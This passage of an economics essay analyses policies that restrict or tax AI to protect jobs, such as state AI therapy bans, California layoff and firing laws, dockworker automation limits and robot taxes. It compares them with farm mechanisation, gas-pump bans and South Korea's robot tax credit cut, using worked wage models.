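Farmers who lost workers could turn to machines, other crops or other workers. Unions and some legislators now want to limit the technology itself. An AI restriction is a rule, tax or contract that limits the use of AI in place of workers. An AI slowdown is a policy that delays the building or use of AI in general.

Most of the American measures come from the states. President Donald Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but Illinois and others kept doing so (Levy 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). In California, unions asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign nine AI bills in 2026 and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Newsom signed seven and vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor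 most of what it demanded*).

Only some of these measures aim to protect jobs:

| Measure | Status | Main stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois ban on AI therapy | In force since August 2025 | Protect patients |
| California limit on lawyers' use of AI | Signed September 2026 | Keep lawyers responsible for their work |
| East and Gulf Coast port contract | In force until September 2030 | Protect jobs |
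| California limit on firing by AI | Signed September 2026 | Make a person review the decision |
| California notices of AI layoffs | Signed September 2026 | Collect data on job losses |
| New York layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Collect data on job losses |
| New York annual AI reports | Passed June 2026, not yet signed in late August | Collect data on hiring and business practices |
| US "robot tax" | Proposed | Help displaced workers |
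| New York halt on big data centers | Announced July 2026, for one year | Weigh energy and climate risks |
| US ban on superintelligence | Proposed | Safety |

AI can already do part of the work in many of the jobs these measures cover. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can write and test software. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers use agents to score job applications and reject some before a person reads them. A woman who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, a health care company, told Johnson that, because her voice is hoarse, she struggles with software that scores her empathy. Chatbots can draft legal briefs and hold conversations that resemble therapy. Machines have taken over less of the work of handling objects, though driverless vehicles move cargo at some California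 ports.

### Bans on AI doing a job

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bans AI from doing the central part of a therapist's job. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions, detect emotions, or write a treatment plan that the therapist does not review. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

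Therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and write up their notes. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing. The act therefore protects the therapist's conversation with the client but not a billing clerk's job. It also exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so it may well not cover a person who confides in a general-purpose chatbot instead of paying a therapist.

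The act's stated purpose, which does not mention jobs, is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers. But the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which enforces the act, wrote in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that the act would also protect the jobs of the state's "thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The state's association of social workers supported the act, and it passed unanimously, according to the department. Legislators did not have to choose between protecting patients and protecting workers.

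Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). A California bill would have let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy, its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, told Ibarra (2026) in *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*. Newsom vetoed it, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

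Newsom signed a law that stops lawyers from fully handing over core legal work to AI, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgment. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the law as a way to keep lawyers responsible for practicing law. A partner who checks and signs a brief that AI drafted has not fully handed over the work, but might no longer need the junior lawyer who used to draft it.

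### Rules that require a human

The port contract on the East and Gulf Coasts is the clearest American example of a limit on machines that workers won to keep their jobs. The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union, went on strike for three days in October 2024. Its previous contract had barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections for workers, according to Fortune (2024). Disagreements about automation halted talks on a new contract several times.

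The new contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", according to Supply Chain Dive. Employers must also consult the union much earlier before buying software or equipment. The union announced in *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025) that nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved the contract, which lasts until 30 September 2030.

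The ban still allows machines that need fewer people. FreightWaves reports that the contract, which covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, lets ports introduce limited automation if they guarantee union jobs. A crane that one person supervises from an office would not be "devoid of human interaction", so the job guarantees may protect more workers than the ban does.

Pay under the contract rises 62 percent over six years, but the union's power to stop the flow of goods by striking probably explains more of that raise than the limits on automation do. West Coast dockworkers had the same power and also won large raises in recent years, although their employers could bring in new technology without consulting them. Fortune reports that driverless cargo vehicles eliminated hundreds of jobs at California ports.

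Film and television writers won a similar rule after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike and ran until May 2026, studios could not treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it. Writers could choose to use AI if the studio agreed. The contract protected writers' credit and pay, but one writer with AI could still do work that had once taken several people.

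The California legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy autonomous trucks on public roads. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, supported them to protect road safety and drivers' jobs. Governor Newsom vetoed both bills.

### Layoff notices and limits on dismissal

California's Senate Bill 947 prohibits employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must confirm the decision using other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law covers AI that makes decisions about workers, not AI that does their work, so a manager can still replace a whole department with software.

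A second California law, Senate Bill 951, addresses replacement, but only by requiring employers to report it. California already required 60 days' notice when an employer lays off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site that employs at least 75. If AI or other automation caused the layoff wholly or in large part, the notice must now also list the jobs lost, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of technology. The text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

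The original bill would have stopped employers from firing affected workers without good cause during the 60 days and let those workers bid first on other positions at the company, according to a California Legislature (2026) analysis. The signed law includes neither protection. It also leaves the existing law's coverage, notice period and penalties unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) by Littler, a law firm that represents employers.

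California's union federation sponsored both bills, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed them over compliance costs and possible penalties. Senate Bill 951 does not keep anyone in a job, so the chamber's objection to it was partly about paperwork. An Assembly analysis described the problem as a lack of reliable data on when and where technology contributes to layoffs.

The law will miss many lost jobs even as a source of data. Suppose a company with 200 people answering calls installs a chatbot. If it lays off 60 of them in one month, it must describe the chatbot in its notice, but it files nothing if 60 leave over two years and it does not replace them. Legislators recognized this gap and told the state's employment department to report by the start of 2028 on how AI affects hiring. The report may recommend public notices from employers that permanently stop hiring for a job because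 of AI.

Another weakness is that companies in New York have little reason to report that AI caused layoffs, because doing so might bring bad publicity and further questions. Since March 2025, the state's layoff form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation". More than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none attributed layoffs to either cause, according to the National Law Review. AI may also have caused few large layoffs in the state.

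In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, the sponsors and a group of unions were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Two U.S. senators, a Republican and a Democrat, also want better data on how AI affects the workforce, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

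Chinese labor law can restrict firing workers to replace them with AI. In December 2025, Beijing's labor bureau published the case of a worker who had collected map data by hand until the company switched to AI and fired him. Arbitrators ruled that the dismissal was illegal. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in circumstances, but the arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the company's own business choice, not such a change. The ruling makes it more expensive to fire a person whose work AI takes over, but companies can still use AI.

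### What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

Employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. Giella reports that the 2026 cuts attributed to AI made up 21 percent of all the cuts the firm counted that year. The companies that cited AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies.

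These numbers do not measure how many jobs AI eliminated, because they depend on the reasons companies give and leave out jobs that companies never filled. A company with falling sales might prefer to tell investors that it is modernizing. By contrast, no company cited automation on New York's form, which suggests that the reason an employer gives may depend on who is asking.

Comparisons between workers are more informative, though the best-known ones date from 2025. Stanford economists led by Erik Brynjolfsson used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations that AI can affect most, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to the occupations it can affect least, after accounting for changes that affected a whole company. Older workers in the same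 occupations did not see a similar decline, and pay changed little.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark through 2024. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Both changed about as much for workers who used chatbots, and at workplaces that encouraged their use, as they did for others. The study could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent.

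The two findings can both be true. Denmark's records mostly follow people who already had jobs, while the American decline was among people at the usual age for getting a first job. Both results would appear if companies stopped hiring beginners before they started firing experienced workers. Higher interest rates and a slowdown in the technology industry also reduced hiring after 2022, and the Stanford comparison can only partly account for these. Both studies' data also predate today's more capable AI agents, so their estimates may be too low for 2026.

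If the American pattern continues, rules about layoffs would not help the young people who lose out, because someone who is never hired cannot receive a layoff notice or challenge a dismissal.

### Taxes and help for displaced workers

No American tax on replacing workers with AI is close to adoption. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a "robot tax" on large companies in October 2025, with the money going to workers harmed by the technology. The idea resembles the tax on harvest machines that the United Farm Workers failed to win in California in 1977.

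Such a tax could discourage companies from replacing workers by making it more expensive, and it could raise money for the workers they replace anyway. Its supporters do not always separate these effects, but the more replacement the tax prevents, the less money it raises. Officials would also have to decide what counts as replacement, which is hard when a company adds software and gradually hires fewer people.

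Other legislators want to help laid-off workers without limiting AI. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed letting people collect unemployment benefits for up to 52 weeks, twice the usual limit, after a sharp rise in unemployment, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Benefits would depend on the unemployment rate, so nobody would have to prove that AI caused a particular layoff.

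### Slowdowns

In July 2026 New York halted the building of large data centers for a year while it weighs energy and climate risks, according to a headline in News 12 Westchester's *Gov. Hochul launches feedback sessions for workers impacted by AI* (2026). Data centers hold the computers that train and run AI models. During the halt, New York companies can still use models that run in other states.

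A national halt would be much harder to avoid. Sanders called for one in December 2025, partly because he expects AI to eliminate many jobs. He has since asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The main concern in the debate over superintelligence is safety, specifically that people could lose control of it. A ban might delay some job losses, but companies could still replace workers with the models they already have.

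Congress has not come close to adopting any of this. In September 2026 the Senate had three AI proposals before it: Sanders's ban, a safety bill from Josh Hawley of Missouri and a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy of Louisiana. None had a date for a vote (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, but that does not show that they want to stop its development.

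The closest farm precedent for a pause in AI development, Bob Bergland's refusal in 1979 to fund labor-saving research, affected only federal money. An AI pause would have to bind private companies, which pay for most of the work. Foreign developers could continue unless their governments joined.

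## What the farm record predicts for limits on AI

When Congress ended the bracero program, it took away one substitute for domestic farm workers and left growers the others, including machines. An AI restriction limits the machines but leaves employers free to hire anyone they can find, so the bracero evidence does not show that AI restrictions would fail to raise pay. The model that Clemens and colleagues used to explain why excluding braceros failed to raise pay implies that a strict limit on machines can raise it, but reduces output.

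The bracero finding applies more directly to keeping foreign workers out of jobs that AI can also do than to limits on AI. If a government stopped companies from hiring foreign programmers, companies would probably have software write more of the code, much as tomato growers bought harvesters, and programmers already in the country would gain little.

### The valley without the machine

In the invented 160-acre valley described earlier, harvesting an acre takes 10 hours by hand and brings in $100, or takes 4 hours by machine and brings in $82. With 1,000 hours of labor, farmers use both methods and pay $3 an hour, with or without the braceros.

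Suppose that the braceros stay and the government bans the machine instead. Harvesting every acre by hand would take 1,600 hours, which the valley does not have. Farmers compete for workers until some of them would do better to take land out of the crop. If an acre earns $50 as pasture, that happens when:

100 − 10w = 50

The wage rises to $5. The workers can harvest 100 acres, and the other 60 become pasture. Workers earn $2,000 more in total and landowners earn $3,200 less, so the valley as a whole loses $1,200.

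A tax on the machine can raise pay without that loss. If farmers must pay $9 for each acre they harvest by machine, the machine brings in $73 after the tax, and the two methods pay equally well when:

100 − 10w = 73 − 4w

The wage is then $4.50. Farmers still harvest 60 acres by hand and 100 by machine, because only that combination uses all the land and all the labor.

| | Machine allowed | Machine banned | Machine taxed at $9 an acre |
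|---|---|---|---|
| Acres harvested by hand | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Acres harvested by machine | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Acres of pasture | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Hourly wage | $3 | $5 | $4.50 |
| Total wages | $3,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| Landowners' income | $11,200 | $8,000 | $8,800 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $0 | $900 |
| Total income | $14,200 | $13,000 | $14,200 |

The tax costs the valley nothing because landowners cannot move their land elsewhere, so they absorb both the tax and the raise. If the tax were above $12, however, machine harvesting would earn less than pasture, and farmers would take land out of the crop as they do under the ban. A call center owner can move money to another business or country much more easily, so a tax on call center software could reduce output well before it raised pay this much.

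All of the gain goes into pay here because the number of hours is fixed. Suppose instead that farmers can hire as many workers as they like at $3.50 an hour, the wage at shops in the next town. They would use machines on every acre, since they would earn $68 an acre instead of $65 by hand, and they would hire 640 hours of labor. A ban would make them hire 1,600 hours, still at $3.50, so it would create jobs without raising anyone's pay. Occupations that require a license or years of training probably resemble the valley with a fixed workforce, at least for a while, whereas those that many people can enter quickly resemble the valley where farmers can hire freely.

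### Ways around a limit

How much of the $2 raise lasts depends on which machines the ban covers. One likely gap is a machine that needs a few more workers than the banned one. Suppose farmers could buy a second kind of harvester that takes 5 hours of labor an acre and brings in $83. At $3 an hour, farmers wouldn't buy it, because it earns $68 an acre after wages and the other methods earn $70. If the ban does not cover it, farmers switch to it as pay rises, and the wage stops at $3.40. The port contract on the East and Gulf Coasts has a similar gap for machines that one person supervises.

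Gaps in a ban's coverage can widen over time. After 1964, patents increased most for the crops that had lost the most workers. A ban that keeps labor expensive would likewise give inventors a reason to design machines it does not cover.

Employers can also move the work, as Del Monte did with white asparagus. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026) applies this argument to South Korea, predicting that companies will invest where they can raise productivity faster. ITIF is a think tank that favors faster adoption of technology, and this is only a forecast, but the asparagus case shows that employers do sometimes move work. The risk varies a great deal by job. A company can move a help desk abroad in months, but dock work is harder to move because a ship bound for Savannah has to unload somewhere nearby.

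Farmers in the valley sell at a world price, but if a ban covered every producer, the smaller crop would raise that price. If farmers got $10 more for each acre, they could pay $6 an hour. A national rule can therefore raise pay more than a state rule can, but customers pay part of the cost.

Some customers will do the work themselves, as people in Illinois may when they confide in a chatbot instead of a therapist. Few farm machines let customers do that.

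Employers can also hire newcomers, as lettuce growers did with their green-card crews. In the valley where the machine is banned, newcomers could work another 600 hours at $5 before the wage began to fall, because farmers would create new jobs by turning pasture back into cropland. For office work, the newcomers might be people in other countries working remotely.

Finally, employers may not admit that they are replacing anyone, which is already a problem with New York's layoff form. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares several designs for a tax on automation and rates a tax triggered by layoffs as hard to audit. It instead recommends taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. Tokens would be easier to measure, but the tax would also fall on AI use that doesn't replace workers, such as a nurse using AI to write up notes.

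### If AI is cheaper at any wage

Farmers in the valley use both methods because each is more profitable at some wages. AI may be more profitable than workers at every wage. If the machine brought in $100 an acre, as much as harvesting by hand, farmers would use it on all 160 acres and need only 640 hours of labor. The wage would fall to whatever the spare workers could earn elsewhere, perhaps far below $3.

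In that case, a ban would still raise the wage to $5, but it would cut the valley's crop and pasture income from $16,000 to $13,000, more than twice the loss in the original example. Better technology increases both workers' gain from a ban and the valley's loss.

Whether automation will slow down on its own depends on the same question. San suggests it might, because AI that displaces workers makes labor more plentiful and cheaper, which gives companies less reason to develop further AI. This would limit both the growth of AI and the unemployment it causes. In the valley, if 300 hours of displaced labor arrived from somewhere else, farmers would harvest 110 acres by hand instead of 60, and the wage would remain $3.

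San's patent study measured the opposite change, a loss of workers, so the suggestion is an inference. Some farm history supports it. Sugar beet growers, for example, lost interest in machines once Mexican workers came back. But tomato growers kept their harvesters when labor became plentiful again, because by then the machines were cheaper than hand picking at the wages growers had to pay.

AI may be more like the tomato harvester than the beet thinner. Once a company has trained a model, using it for one more task can cost very little, so people may not be able to compete even at low wages. AI companies also sell general models to many industries, so cheap labor in one occupation gives them little reason to stop developing them. San's mechanism could still slow the costly parts of automation, such as adapting software to a particular office or building robots to handle goods.

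### If AI makes workers more productive

A limit can also cut pay if it stops workers from using a tool that helps them. Suppose a new picking aid lets a crew harvest an acre by hand in 8 hours instead of 10, at no extra cost. The valley's wage rises from $3 to $4.50, because harvesting by hand now competes better with the machine. Banning the aid would take that raise away. But if the aid cut the time to 6 hours, harvesting every acre by hand would take 960 hours, and some workers would be left over. Their competition for jobs would push pay down.

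Current AI includes both kinds of tools. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and lower-skilled workers. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if AI complements workers. If AI is a perfect substitute, wages fall.

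*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three kinds of worker: those AI can replace, such as customer service agents; those who help build it, such as machine learning engineers; and those who do neither, such as nurses. As long as companies use both AI and replaceable workers for the same tasks, those workers' wage has to match the price of AI, so it falls as AI gets cheaper. The engineers' wage rises faster than the economy grows, and the nurses' wage rises at the same rate as the economy.

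During this period, the builders' wage divided by the replaceable workers' wage is:

w_C / w_S = (Φ × A)^(1/α)

Here A is the productivity of the AI industry, α is the share of the cost of making AI that goes to builders, and Φ is a constant that depends only on α. If α is one half, Φ is also one half, and the ratio is 4 when A is 4 and 9 when A is 6.

The formula does not include the number of workers of either kind, so excluding some of the replaceable workers would not narrow the gap. This resembles the bracero result, and Jackson and Kanik cite the study by Clemens and colleagues as related evidence. Making AI more expensive would narrow the gap. Jackson and Kanik show this with a monopolist who raises the price of AI and sells less of it. Replaceable workers' pay then falls less than it would under competition, but builders' pay rises less and the economy produces less.

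A restriction that raised the price of AI would probably have similar effects. Nurses' pay tracks total output, so their pay would fall too. In the valley, landowners alone paid for the raise, but in a whole economy other workers would pay for part of it.

### Laws against pumping your own gas

Few governments have banned a labor-saving method to keep people employed, but two American states have banned self-service gas. New Jersey has barred drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949, and Oregon did the same in 1951, according to the Knee Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026). Both laws began as safety measures, and Oregon also wanted to protect jobs. Oregon allowed self-service in rural areas from 2018 and ended its ban in 2023.

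The bans seem to have created jobs. *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (Oregon Office of Economic Analysis, 2012) estimates that Oregon had 9,810 gas station employees and would have had 7,403 at Washington State's rate per person. Oregon therefore had about a third more workers, but a tenth fewer stations, than it would have had at Washington's rate. The comparison covers two states at one date, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

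Prices provide better evidence because Oregon's partial repeal allows a comparison. The economist Vitor Melo compared gas prices before and after 2018 in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, where the self-service ban ended, and in larger counties, where it stayed. Melo used daily prices that stations and drivers reported to the website GasBuddy between 2016 and 2019. Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey the benefits of self-service gasoline* (2022) reproduces the study's abstract. Gas became 4.4 cents a gallon cheaper where drivers could pump their own, according to Reason's *Jersey Girls' Refusal To Pump Gas Is Costing Everyone*. That saves a household with three drivers about $90 a year.

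The Cato Institute (2023) says repealing the bans on self-service gas would probably save drivers more in cities, where labor costs more. But The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas* notes that attendants reduce accidents, which lowers stations' insurance costs, and expects repeal to save New Jersey drivers only a few cents a gallon. An earlier study also put the cost of the bans at 3 to 5 cents a gallon. These estimates contradict Scott's claim in *Fill'er Up* (2007) that the bans could bring social and economic benefits without raising prices, but they do not show whether the jobs are worth the extra cost.

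The Knee Center reports that attendants generally earn the minimum wage, about $16 an hour in New Jersey. Many people can do the work, so stations can hire more of them without raising pay, as farmers could when shops in the next town set the wage. The bans also covered the market more completely than most AI restrictions do, because drivers could not buy gas from abroad and every station in the state faced the same rule.

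### South Korea's cut in its robot subsidy

South Korea raised the cost of automation without banning it. Companies there could subtract part of the price of automated equipment, including robots, from their tax bills. In 2018 the government cut this credit from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized companies and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones, and left it at 7 percent for small ones. Newspapers called the change a robot tax. An affected company that bought a $100,000 robot paid $2,000 more for it after the credit.

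Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, compared the affected companies with small ones, and Korean industries with the same industries in Japan. After the tax credit cut, Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots a year than their Japanese counterparts, a very large difference for a 2 percent rise in cost. The new government was also raising other taxes on large companies and cutting other credits, which may have made them cautious about investing in general. The comparison is good evidence that the cut reduced robot purchases, but other causes probably explain part of the 30 percent difference.

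The effect on jobs was smaller and less certain. The abstract reports that affected companies hired more people, but the detailed results in Braun's *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026) are more mixed. Employment rose about 2 percent more at affected companies than at the small ones, a difference not distinguishable from zero. It rose about 4 percent at the older and larger companies that could most easily raise money. Their spending on staff rose only about 1 percent, also not distinguishable from zero, so the new workers were probably low-paid. Companies that were short of money cut their investment and did not hire extra workers.

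Braun reports that another study, by Kang and colleagues (2024), found 3.8 percent more jobs but lower earnings per worker at companies with sales between 50 and 200 billion won. Both studies therefore suggest more jobs without higher pay, as at the gas stations. South Korea also raised its minimum wage sharply in 2018, which may have discouraged hiring at the small companies in Braun's comparison group. If so, Braun's estimate includes some jobs that the tax change did not create.

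The companies that could easily raise money also sold about 6 percent more after the cut. Braun and the other researchers think the subsidy had led them to buy robots that were not worth the price. Ending such a subsidy can raise output, but taxing machines that are worth buying would more likely lower it. The Korean result is therefore better evidence for ending tax breaks on automation than for taxing it.

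The results of a Japanese tax break seem to conflict with Korea's. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, found that eligible companies bought more robots, and that companies employed more people one to three years after adopting them. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, found that Korean companies also hired more people after adopting robots or AI, though the share of income going to workers fell where AI raised productivity.

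These results suggest that a limit on AI could reduce employment at some of the companies it covers, especially if their competitors are exempt. They do not show that automation created jobs overall. A company may buy robots because it expects to grow, and it may take customers from rivals that then lay people off. A California grower with a tomato harvester could plant more and hire sorters while the state's harvest workforce shrank.

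### The economic case for slowing automation

A company that replaces a worker counts its own savings but not the costs that fall on other people. Several economists think some of these costs are large enough to justify slowing or taxing automation.

One such cost is the income that laid-off workers can no longer spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas 2026) describes a market in which companies automate even though they would all earn more if they all automated less. In its illustrative example, a task costs $100 when a worker does it and $30 when AI does, so automating it saves $70. The laid-off worker replaces 30 percent of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal companies share the market, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

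Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax of that size, $31.50 for each automated task, would correct the problem in their model, while retraining or a universal basic income would not. Their basic model assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry, but they find that the problem remains when owners spend some of it there. In a whole economy, some of the money would go to other industries. *Don't tax the robot*, a 2025 column in The Korea Times, argues that savings from automation come back as wages, profits and lower prices. The farm record has little evidence on this. The clearest hint comes from the 1930s, when towns that lost Mexican families also lost customers, which may have contributed to the fall in employment.

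The speed of change may impose another cost. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi found that companies automate too quickly when displaced workers take a long time to find new occupations and cannot borrow to support themselves in the meantime. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, adds a limit on how many people can retrain at once. The number who finish retraining each year is:

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

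Here U is the number of people trying to retrain, Z is the most people the system can retrain in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people finish when there is no queue. Suppose Z is 100 people a year and ρ is 1. If 20 people are trying to retrain, about 18 finish in a year. If 200 are trying, about 86 finish, and if 400 are, about 98 do. Each person's chance of finishing within the year falls from 91 percent when U is 20 to 25 percent when U is 400. Some people give up waiting and leave the labor force.

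Levy Yeyati compared two paths that both eventually automate about 35 percent of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. At the peak, the slow path displaces 2.6 percent of the workforce a year and the fast path almost 9 percent. The share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good is 8 percent on the slow path and 26 percent on the fast one.

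Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that faster adoption would be worth the harm only if full adoption raised labor productivity by at least 7.2 percent, counting the value of the free time of people who stop working, or 12 percent if only market output counts. If the retraining system could handle many more people, the 7.2 percent threshold would fall to 3.4 percent. A government could therefore expand retraining instead of slowing AI, though this would take time.

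Farm workers had neither option. Machines took over most of California's tomato harvest in two seasons, and nobody retrained the pickers. But the bracero studies measured pay and jobs across each state's farm workforce and did not track the workers machines displaced, so they cannot test Levy Yeyati's prediction.

Some economists favor taxing automation to reduce inequality. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) finds that it is best to tax robots while today's routine workers are still in the workforce, because those workers are too far into their careers to switch. Younger people can choose other occupations, so the reason for the tax eventually disappears. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning make a related argument for taxing new technology when the government cannot identify and compensate everyone who loses from it. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of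 AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual work, and that this could happen soon.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make a case for gradual adoption that doesn't depend on wages. In their model, a powerful technology may cause harm that becomes clear only as people use it, so it is best to adopt it gradually and learn about the harm along the way. This argument supports slowing AI even if workers gain nothing from the slowdown, but the bracero record provides no evidence for or against it.

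### The case against

The main objection to limits is that there are cheaper ways to help the workers who lose. When the machine first arrives in the valley, it cuts the wage from $5 to $3, but landowners gain $3,200 and workers lose only $2,000. Landowners could repay the workers in full and still be $1,200 better off. Jackson and Kanik recommend the same approach for AI, which would not require the government to limit the technology. They would tax the workers whose pay AI raises most, and AI companies' profits if there is little competition, and give the money to the workers AI replaces.

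The model assumes that taxes on wages don't change how much people work. If high taxes discouraged people from becoming AI engineers, compensation would cost more than the model implies. The larger difficulty is political. The tomato harvester saved enough money to compensate the pickers who lost their jobs, but nobody compensated them. Someone who expects that to happen again could reasonably prefer a ban that costs $1,200 to compensation that never arrives.

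The other main objection is that a tax on robots would discourage investment. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) finds that the best tax on robots is zero, because in their model the harm from discouraging investment year after year outweighs the gain from a more equal distribution. They would mostly cut taxes on consumption and on low-skilled workers' wages instead. Their result differs from Guerreiro and colleagues' partly because Nakatani and Miyamoto emphasize the long run, while Guerreiro and colleagues favor a temporary tax to help workers who are already in their careers.

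The farm evidence supports concern about investment, since exclusion lowered the value of farmland for decades even though growers bought machines. Landowners bore those losses because they could not move their land. AI companies and their customers can move much of their business, so workers might bear more of the cost of limits on AI.

A tax on automation may also be hard to administer. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a research review, cites critics who think such taxes are hard to define and justify. South Korea avoided most of the difficulty by changing a credit that companies already had to claim for specific equipment, and the review cites work suggesting that this change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. But replacing an employee with software may not involve buying any equipment.

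Governments might also need to tax AI to raise revenue, rather than to protect jobs. If AI did most work, taxes on wages would no longer raise enough money. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting something that is still growing, because the more the government takes now, the less there will be later. The right tax rate then depends on how much people value the future relative to the present.

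### Predictions for each kind of limit

The farm evidence is strongest for policies that exclude workers, because economists measured the effects of several of them. California's proposed tax on harvest machines never passed, so nobody knows from experience how a limit on farm machines would have affected pay. The table's predictions for AI restrictions depend on the farm model, the gasoline bans and the Korean tax change, and they are more reliable about the direction of the effects than about their size.

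| Measure | Main escape left open | Pay of the workers it protects | Their jobs | Output | Farm evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping foreign workers out of jobs that AI can do | AI | No detectable gain | Little or no gain | Lower where AI cannot do the work | Strong on pay, weaker on jobs |
| Ban on AI doing a job | Customers' own AI; sellers in other places | Higher if few people can enter the occupation | More | Lower, or more expensive | Indirect: the model predicts it, but no farm ban existed |
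| Rule requiring a human | Machines that need fewer people | Little change unless a union can also strike | Somewhat more | Slightly lower | Weak: growers who accepted limits had to compete with growers who had not |
| Layoff notices and limits on firing by AI | Not hiring | No change | Brief delay in some losses | Almost no change | None |
| Tax on automation | Moving the work; software that the tax misses | Slightly higher if the work cannot move | Slightly more | Lower if investment leaves | Indirect: labor costs changed what growers bought and inventors patented |
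| Refusing public money for automation research | Private and foreign developers | No visible change | No visible change | Possibly lower later | Weak: nobody measured the effect of the 1979 refusal |
| AI slowdown | Existing models; foreign developers | Delayed losses for workers AI replaces, delayed gains for those it helps | Delayed losses, and more time to retrain | Lower while it lasts | Weak: slower mechanization coincided with plentiful labor |
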